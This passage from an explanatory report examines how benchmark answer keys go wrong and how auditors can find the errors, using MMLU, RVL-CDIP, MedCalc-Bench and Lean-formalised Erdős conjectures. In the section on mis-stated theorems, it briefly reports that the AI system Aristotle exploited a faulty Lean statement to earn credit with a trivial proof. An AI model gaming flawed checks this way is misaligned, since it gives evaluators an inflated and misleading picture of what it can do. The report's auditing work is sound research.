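Both figures depend on GPT-5.4 as the judge, which would probably approve a wrong label if strong models generally gave that answer. The method also leaves out the 1,685 questions that every generative model answered alike. Most of these answers matched the label, but the method would miss any mistake that every model shared with the key's author.

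The flagged questions also show how errors in answer keys spread. Land and Bikel found that mistakes from MMLU-Pro and from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, had passed unchanged into preference benchmarks, sometimes into many generated variants of one question. A builder who uses a wrong key to compare two answers will label the one that matches it as better, even if the other is correct. An auditor who then checks the preference benchmark against the original key will find that they agree, because its labels came from that key.

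*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong 2025) describes three statistics based on the assumption that a single ability underlies all the answers to a test. A question that strong models unexpectedly fail does not fit this assumption, so it goes to an expert. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions sent to experts were flawed, counting ambiguous questions and grading mistakes as well as wrong keys. This figure covers only those questions, so it does not show how many flawed questions the method missed.

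Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, kept the recorded answer to each question and replaced all the other options with the names of cities. The right answer should then be obvious, so they flagged questions that several models still failed and had people review them. They tested three small models on 1,000 sampled questions from each of four benchmarks, and report that their flags agree to some extent with the MMLU-Redux annotations.

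This method should catch garbled questions and absurd keys, but a plausible wrong key will usually pass. Suppose the options for the question about 2,3-dichlorobutane are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the key is 4. The altered version offers 4 and the names of three cities. A model that correctly answers 3 on the original question will still choose 4 on the altered one, because 3 is no longer an option.

### How models come to repeat a mistake

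RVL-CDIP is a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, which models must sort into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every page and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

Yet the best published accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8%, which means the leading model disagrees with 480 of the 40,000 test labels. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, about 4,200 of their labels are wrong. Even if all 480 disagreements are label errors, the model matches the other 3,720 or so wrong labels, about 89% of the total. An automatic search for disagreements between this model and the labels would therefore find at most about one error in nine.

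The models learned from 320,000 pages with the same kind of labels. Random mistakes are hard to learn because they follow no rule, but a model can learn a consistent mistake, such as filing one type of letter under another category, and score higher on the test by reproducing it. This is easier because 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set.

The original release did not define its categories. Larson and Leach had to write their own definitions, so some of the 10.5% are differences of definition. This does not help an auditor who relies on models, because a model can learn a consistent difference of definition as easily as a consistent error.

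Language models do not normally train on a test's answer key, but they still often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on 1,500 image questions from the MMStar benchmark. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced this to 26% or 27%.

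Errors in the key may explain part of that agreement. When two models both give the true answer to a wrongly keyed question, the comparison counts this as a shared mistake. On 134 of the questions, all the models that gave a usable answer chose the same non-key option, and no one had checked those keys as part of the study.

In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, a collection of 71 models' responses to 13,868 MMLU questions, no model matched the key on a question about how many signatures a state may require from new political candidates. Either the key is wrong or every model misjudged the same point of constitutional law, and the responses alone don't establish which.

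Models may share a mistake because the texts they learned from contain it. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, studied mistakes that official bodies had published and then corrected. For instance, the French text of Directive 2002/15/EC originally required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and a correction changed this to two. A legal dataset used to train language models still contained 1,989 of 2,082 such mistakes (95.5%).

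Gracia then wrote 59 questions whose answer depends on whether the model knows the correction, and asked five models to answer them without any documents. Most answers matched neither the original text nor the corrected one. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) contained the mistake. All five models gave the corrected answer on six questions and the mistaken one on three. On one of those three, they said a safety test for plastics that touch food was optional, as in the original text, but the corrected text makes it compulsory.

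A question writer who relied on the original text would record the mistake as the correct answer, and models that repeated it would get credit.

The study does not prove that the models learned these mistakes from the datasets. Gracia expected a model trained on legal texts to prefer the mistaken versions more often than its general base model did, but it did not. The models' preference for the mistaken versions also does not seem strong. When they saw both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version had its date and one was labeled a correction, they chose the corrected one 93% of the time.

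The evidence has other limits. A single AI model did most of the reading and judging, and a law student reviewed only some of the examples. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool used in the study.

### Checking the answers that nobody disputes

To find errors they would otherwise miss, auditors can check a random sample of questions regardless of how anyone answered them, as Gema and colleagues did for MMLU. If specialists are scarce, auditors can instead check all the disputed questions and a random sample of the rest.

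In the illustration with 1,000 questions, this would mean reading all 160 questions the model was marked wrong on and, say, 100 of the 840 it was marked right on. The sample of 100 should contain three or four wrong keys. If the auditor finds four, scaling up from 100 questions to 840 gives an estimate of about 34 wrong keys among the answers marked right. Subtracting those 34 marks and adding the 60 that the model unfairly lost gives an accuracy of 86.6%, close to the true 87%.

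The margin of error is about three points either way because the estimate is based on a handful of discovered errors. Reading 400 of the agreed questions would reduce it to about one point. Larger samples are expensive and most of their questions will be sound, so auditors understandably prefer the disputed ones.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve matched the answer key on 1,448 questions, and none matched it on 107. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the 107, another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from the 1,448 undisputed questions.

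To guard against bias, the researchers shuffled the three groups together and did not show the auditor the group or any model's answer. The auditor could see the key but had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined every flag, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

| Questions | Audited | Flags that stood | Key wrong or outdated | Ambiguous, or another answer equally good |
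|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 19 | 46 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Matched by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the questions that all twelve models missed is whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of outcome in stroke patients. They answered "no", but the key is "yes".

On 94 of the 107 missed questions, at least eight models agreed on one answer that differed from the key. The second reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer on only 45 of these 94. In Yue and Vance's study, the experts sided with the models in 61 of 69 cases. A majority of models is therefore weaker evidence against a key in these medical benchmarks than a unanimous panel of models is in MMLU.

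Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and hardly changed the models' ranking. Much of the rise is automatic because every model had missed 65 of those questions. Dropping those 65 alone would lift the best model from 88.3% to 90.2%.

The audit found no errors in its sample of 60 undisputed questions. This is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the error rate could still be as high as about 5%. That would mean as many as 70 faulty questions among the 1,448 undisputed ones, more than half the number the whole audit found. In the illustration above, where 30 of the 840 agreed answers rest on wrong keys, a sample of 60 would miss all 30 about one time in nine.

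The audit also left out 1,076 questions on which the four leading models agreed but the twelve models had mixed results. Some of these questions could have wrong keys, with the leading models giving the same wrong answer as the key and weaker models not.

The more serious limitation is that the auditor was itself a model, Claude Opus 5.5. Nananukul and Kejriwal had no clinician review the keys, though they released the flagged questions so that clinicians could. If a popular medical textbook contains a mistake, Claude may have learned it along with the twelve models it was checking. It would then have approved the wrong key on exactly the questions that the sample of 60 was meant to test.

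## Checking a key against computation, proof and published evidence

A calculation, a machine-checked proof or a published source can expose a mistake that a key's author shares with the people and models who review it. But someone still has to decide which formula applies, whether a theorem matches the question, or whether a source is up to date.

### Recomputing the answer

If a question has a known rule and complete data, anyone can recompute the answer and compare it with the key. For 2,3-dichlorobutane, a short program can list the four combinations, turn each one end to end, and count how many are still different. It returns 3, so the key is wrong. But a chemist who forgot the symmetry would write the program without the turning step, and it would return 4.

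MedCalc-Bench is a set of 11,100 questions that pair a patient's published case notes with one of 55 medical calculations. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, use the LACE score as an example, which estimates the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital. Their patient has a LACE score of 11, with 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for a score of 2 on an index of other illnesses, and 2 for two visits to the emergency department in recent months.

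GPT-3.5 matched the notes in MedCalc-Bench to suitable questions, GPT-4 extracted the facts that each calculation needs, and the benchmark's developers wrote scripts to do the arithmetic. The developers then reviewed the 1,047 test questions by hand. Because specialists did not write these keys, MedCalc-Bench provides little evidence of how often specialists err, but recomputation works the same way whoever wrote the key.

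Ye and colleagues first gave each test question, with its key and the facts behind it, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search. They ran the check five times per question and flagged a key if at least four runs found a clinically significant error. They flagged 279 keys (26.6%). A physician looked at seven of the flags and agreed with all of them.

They then had Gemini compute each answer from the notes and the question alone. It could look up the formula, run calculations in Python, and answer "unknown" if the notes lacked something essential. They accepted an answer when at least four of five runs agreed, or when three agreed and another came close. Of the 887 accepted answers, 220 differed from the key by more than 5% (the benchmark's tolerance) and 66 were "unknown". Together these are 27.3% of the test. The two rates are close, but this is weak confirmation because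 the same model produced both.

The faults came from every stage of the original process. GPT-4 had apparently confused albumin with haemoglobin in one patient and extracted a physiologically impossible value. One script counted part of a coma score twice. One question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's was low.

### What the physicians decided

Three physicians on the team computed answers to 50 questions on which the old and new answers disagreed strongly. In most cases they saw neither answer. The physicians' answers agreed with the new answers on 37 questions and with the original keys on 10, so they agreed with neither on at least three. Only one physician judged each question, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that physicians can make mistakes or disagree.

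If 80% of all 286 disputed keys were wrong, as in this sample, about 22% of the test's keys would be wrong. That estimate could be too high, because the physicians saw some of the largest disagreements, or too low, because they reviewed none of the other 761 questions. On 160 of those, Gemini's runs did not agree on an answer. On the remaining 601, its answer matched the key, so any mistake that GPT-4 and Gemini shared is still in the key. The physicians could have tested for shared mistakes by reviewing a random sample of these questions.

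In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) worked alone with several language models to compare the benchmark's code for all 55 calculations with the clinical sources. He found more than 20 errors, including some that can be confirmed without a medical opinion. One script misspelled the name of the entry for liver disease, so it never added the points for that condition. Another gave the molecular weight of bilirubin as 548.66 instead of 584.66.

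Other cases do need one. Krohn-Grimberghe counts the replacement of MELD-Na, a score for liver disease, with the newer MELD 3.0 as a correction, but elsewhere he describes different versions of MELD as valid. Many case notes follow a patient over weeks or months, and the physicians on Ye's team found that the questions rarely specify which date to use. A program will return a precise answer for any date it is given.

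### Training on the old keys and the new ones

Ye and colleagues also measured how wrong keys affect a model trained on them. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each answer that matches the key. Both copies trained on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original keys and the other with keys recomputed by Gemini.

Before training, each copy answered 28% of the 50 physician-checked questions correctly. Late in training, the copy trained on the original keys averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the new keys averaged 51.9%. The 13.5-point difference is about seven questions and comes from one training run on each set of keys, so its exact size is uncertain. The two sets of keys also disagreed strongly on these questions, which makes the difference larger than it would be on typical questions.

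The gap between the two copies was about nine points on the 887 test questions with recomputed answers, but those answers came from Gemini, so the grading favoured the copy trained on Gemini's answers. The gap was about one point on three other sets of medical questions. The wrong keys were therefore mainly harmful on the type of question they came from, and even the copy trained on them improved.

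### Replacing the key with a proof

Some questions need no answer key, because they ask for an object with stated properties, such as a graph or a polynomial, and a program can test whether a proposed object has those properties. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that most open problems in mathematics instead ask for a proof of a general statement. The test programs can also fail, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from an earlier benchmark of this kind because their programs would not reliably recognise correct solutions.

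FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model solves one by proving or disproving it in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. Another program, Comparator, accepts the proof only if it proves exactly the recorded statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes the kernel's check again from scratch.

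One of the conjectures is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Doubling each time gives a set of n numbers whose largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured, in a problem he dated to 1931, that the largest number in such a set can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. A key written from expert opinion a few months earlier might well have recorded the conjecture as true.

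That disproof cost $405, above the benchmark's limit of $300 per problem, so it did not count towards the score. Within the limit, Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures and four other models settled none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, including solutions from outside Epoch.

Experts still decide what the test contains. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures from 652 open ones and calls the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". Fifty of the Lean statements come from a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked each translation.

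A correct argument can also fail a test that requires a Lean proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes putting a breakthrough into Lean as essentially a separate project. The proof may depend on standard results missing from Lean's library, which the model would then have to prove too. Problems that the library cannot yet express cannot be tested this way at all. First Proof, another benchmark of research mathematics, accepts proofs in ordinary language, but it needed thirty expert referees to judge 39 submissions, so its results again depend on expert agreement.

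### How a mis-stated theorem passes

The kernel checks a proof against the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean. If that theorem differs from the intended one, a valid proof of the wrong theorem passes and the model gets credit.

Such differences are easy to overlook because Lean's conventions are not always those of ordinary mathematics. Its natural numbers include 0, and for them 2 − 3 equals 0. *Formal Conjectures* describes a contributor who defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every i. The polynomial x + 1 should qualify, but Lean gives it a coefficient of 0 for x² and every higher power. Every polynomial has such zero coefficients, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfies the definition.

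If no polynomial meets the definition of having odd coefficients, a theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" is vacuously true, and a theorem that such a polynomial exists is false and easy to refute. Proving the first or refuting the second would count as a solution in FrontierMath Erdős, because a model may prove either a conjecture or its negation.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that the Lean version of Erdős's problem 480 required m to be non-zero when it should have required n to be non-zero. The mathematician John Baez says that Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, exploited the mistake to find a trivial proof.

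Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 mis-stated theorems in a collection that now has 7,559 statements. In 252 cases, the source was clear and the error arose in the translation. The maintainers also audited a fixed set of 100 statements after releasing it and found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. At the same rate, the 50 statements in FrontierMath Erdős would contain seven errors, but Bloom selected those statements himself and studied the solutions, so the number is probably smaller.

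Mis-stated theorems can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two models had solved none of them before the corrections, and afterwards one solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores. One benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and their effects then partly cancel out.

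*OEIS Open* (2026), a similar test, reduces the risk by using conjectures about integer sequences. This probably helps partly because a reviewer can compute a sequence's first few terms from its Lean definition and compare them with the published ones.

A proof can also certify an ordinary answer key. For a question such as "What is the smallest n with this property?", *Formal Conjectures* records the answer separately, together with a theorem stating that the answer is correct. It must also specify what kind of number the answer is. In Lean, "1 / 2 × 2" equals 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, whose division rounds down, so a solver could prove either answer if the kind of number were not specified.

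### When the published source is wrong

When a rater disputes a key, anyone can check the key against the source it cites. FutureHouse tested HLE's chemistry and biology keys this way. If the source and the key disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

Erdős stated problem 124 in three papers but omitted a key condition in two of them. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that without this condition the problem follows from a known result. Nobody noticed this until the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to the AI system Aristotle, which proved the weaker version within hours.

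Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the solution was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the Lean statement. The statement contained an unintended extra condition, but according to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof did not depend on it. The remaining fault was an omission in two of the three Erdős papers that state the problem. Someone who checked the Lean statement against either of those two would have approved it, but checking it against the third would have revealed the omission.

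Sometimes a reader can test a source with arithmetic. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x

The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation (both sides equal 16) and gives u = 2. The left side of the formula is then 1 + 2√3, or about 4.46. The formula fails because this is not a power of 2 + √3, whose powers are 1, 3.73, 13.93 and so on. Swapping x and u on the left gives 2 + √3, which is correct.

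A source that was correct when published can also go out of date. Doctors convert doses of opioid drugs into equivalent doses of morphine to compare them. Ye and colleagues report that until 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12. In its current guideline, the CDC uses 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. A methadone dose of 80 mg a day is therefore equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Some American states still publish figures that reflect the old rule, so the writer of a key can cite an official document for either answer.

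### What each kind of evidence needs

| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | Where it works | What experts still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The data in the question and a formula or program | An answer to compare with the key | Medical scores, numerical problems in physics and chemistry, counting problems | Which formula and version apply, and how to read the data |
| Formal proof | A theorem and a proof, both in Lean | Acceptance or rejection | Mathematics that Lean's library can express | Whether the theorem means what the question means |
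| Published source | A citation | A passage that supports or contradicts the key, or no relevant passage | Medicine, law, biology, history | Whether the source is right, current and relevant |

Some questions can be checked in more than one way. For a medical score, a published guideline supplies the formula and a program does the arithmetic. A question based on a contributor's unpublished laboratory work may not be checkable by computation, proof or published evidence. The best available check may then be a second specialist who answers without seeing the key.

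### Keys that nobody can settle yet

A developer can mark such a key as unresolved instead of counting it as correct, as Alibaba's researchers did with part of HLE. Ye and colleagues distinguish questions whose answer is "unknown" from questions that have no new key. The answer is "unknown" when the notes lack information the calculation needs, and a model that says so is marked correct. The team left questions on which Gemini's runs disagreed without a new key and excluded them from scoring.

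Correcting a key also makes earlier scores incomparable with later ones. *Formal Conjectures* gives each release a name, such as "bench-v1-lean4.27.0", that identifies the set of problems and the version of Lean. It never changes a published release and puts corrections only in the next one. Known errors therefore stay in the old version, but anyone can reproduce an old score. A developer who has stored raters' responses can mark them against both versions.

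MedCalc-Bench's developers released versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and began a "Verified" version in December. Ye and colleagues complain that the release notes are too brief to show how the keys changed. They also found that the scores Anthropic published in January 2026 were closer to the scores they measured themselves on the original version than to those on version 1.2, so Anthropic may not have used the corrected keys. The "Verified" version still contains errors. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the 58 answers that GPT-5.2-Thinking got wrong on it to faults in the keys or the scripts.

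A public correction record lets readers see what changed. The best example among these projects is *Formal Conjectures*, where anyone can read proposed changes and the discussion of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The maintainers have also sorted their 291 corrections by cause. For an ordinary answer key, a useful entry would give the old and new answers, the date, the evidence and the name of whoever decided. However, later models may learn the published corrections in training. Epoch AI has the same problem with solved conjectures, and suggests dropping those solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest.

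When some keys remain in doubt, a developer can report a score as a range. Krohn-Grimberghe reported that GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 94.7% on MedCalc-Bench Verified if the disputed answers count as wrong and 97.4% if they count as right. However, he ran the model only on the 198 questions that a weaker model had failed and assumed it would answer the other 902 correctly, so both figures are upper estimates. A one-sided audit has the same weakness.

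The expert advantage can have a range too. On a test with some unresolved keys,

true advantage = (1 − u) × advantage on settled questions + u × advantage on unresolved questions

where u is the unresolved share. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 200 questions are unresolved and that experts lead by 35 points on the other 160. If experts tend to share the authors' mistakes, they might answer 20% of the unresolved questions correctly while non-experts guess and get 25%. The overall advantage is then 27 points. If the experts know better and get 70%, it is 37.

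The developer would report an advantage of 27 to 37 points and state both assumptions beside it. If recomputation or a published source then settled 20 of the 40 questions, the range would narrow to five points.
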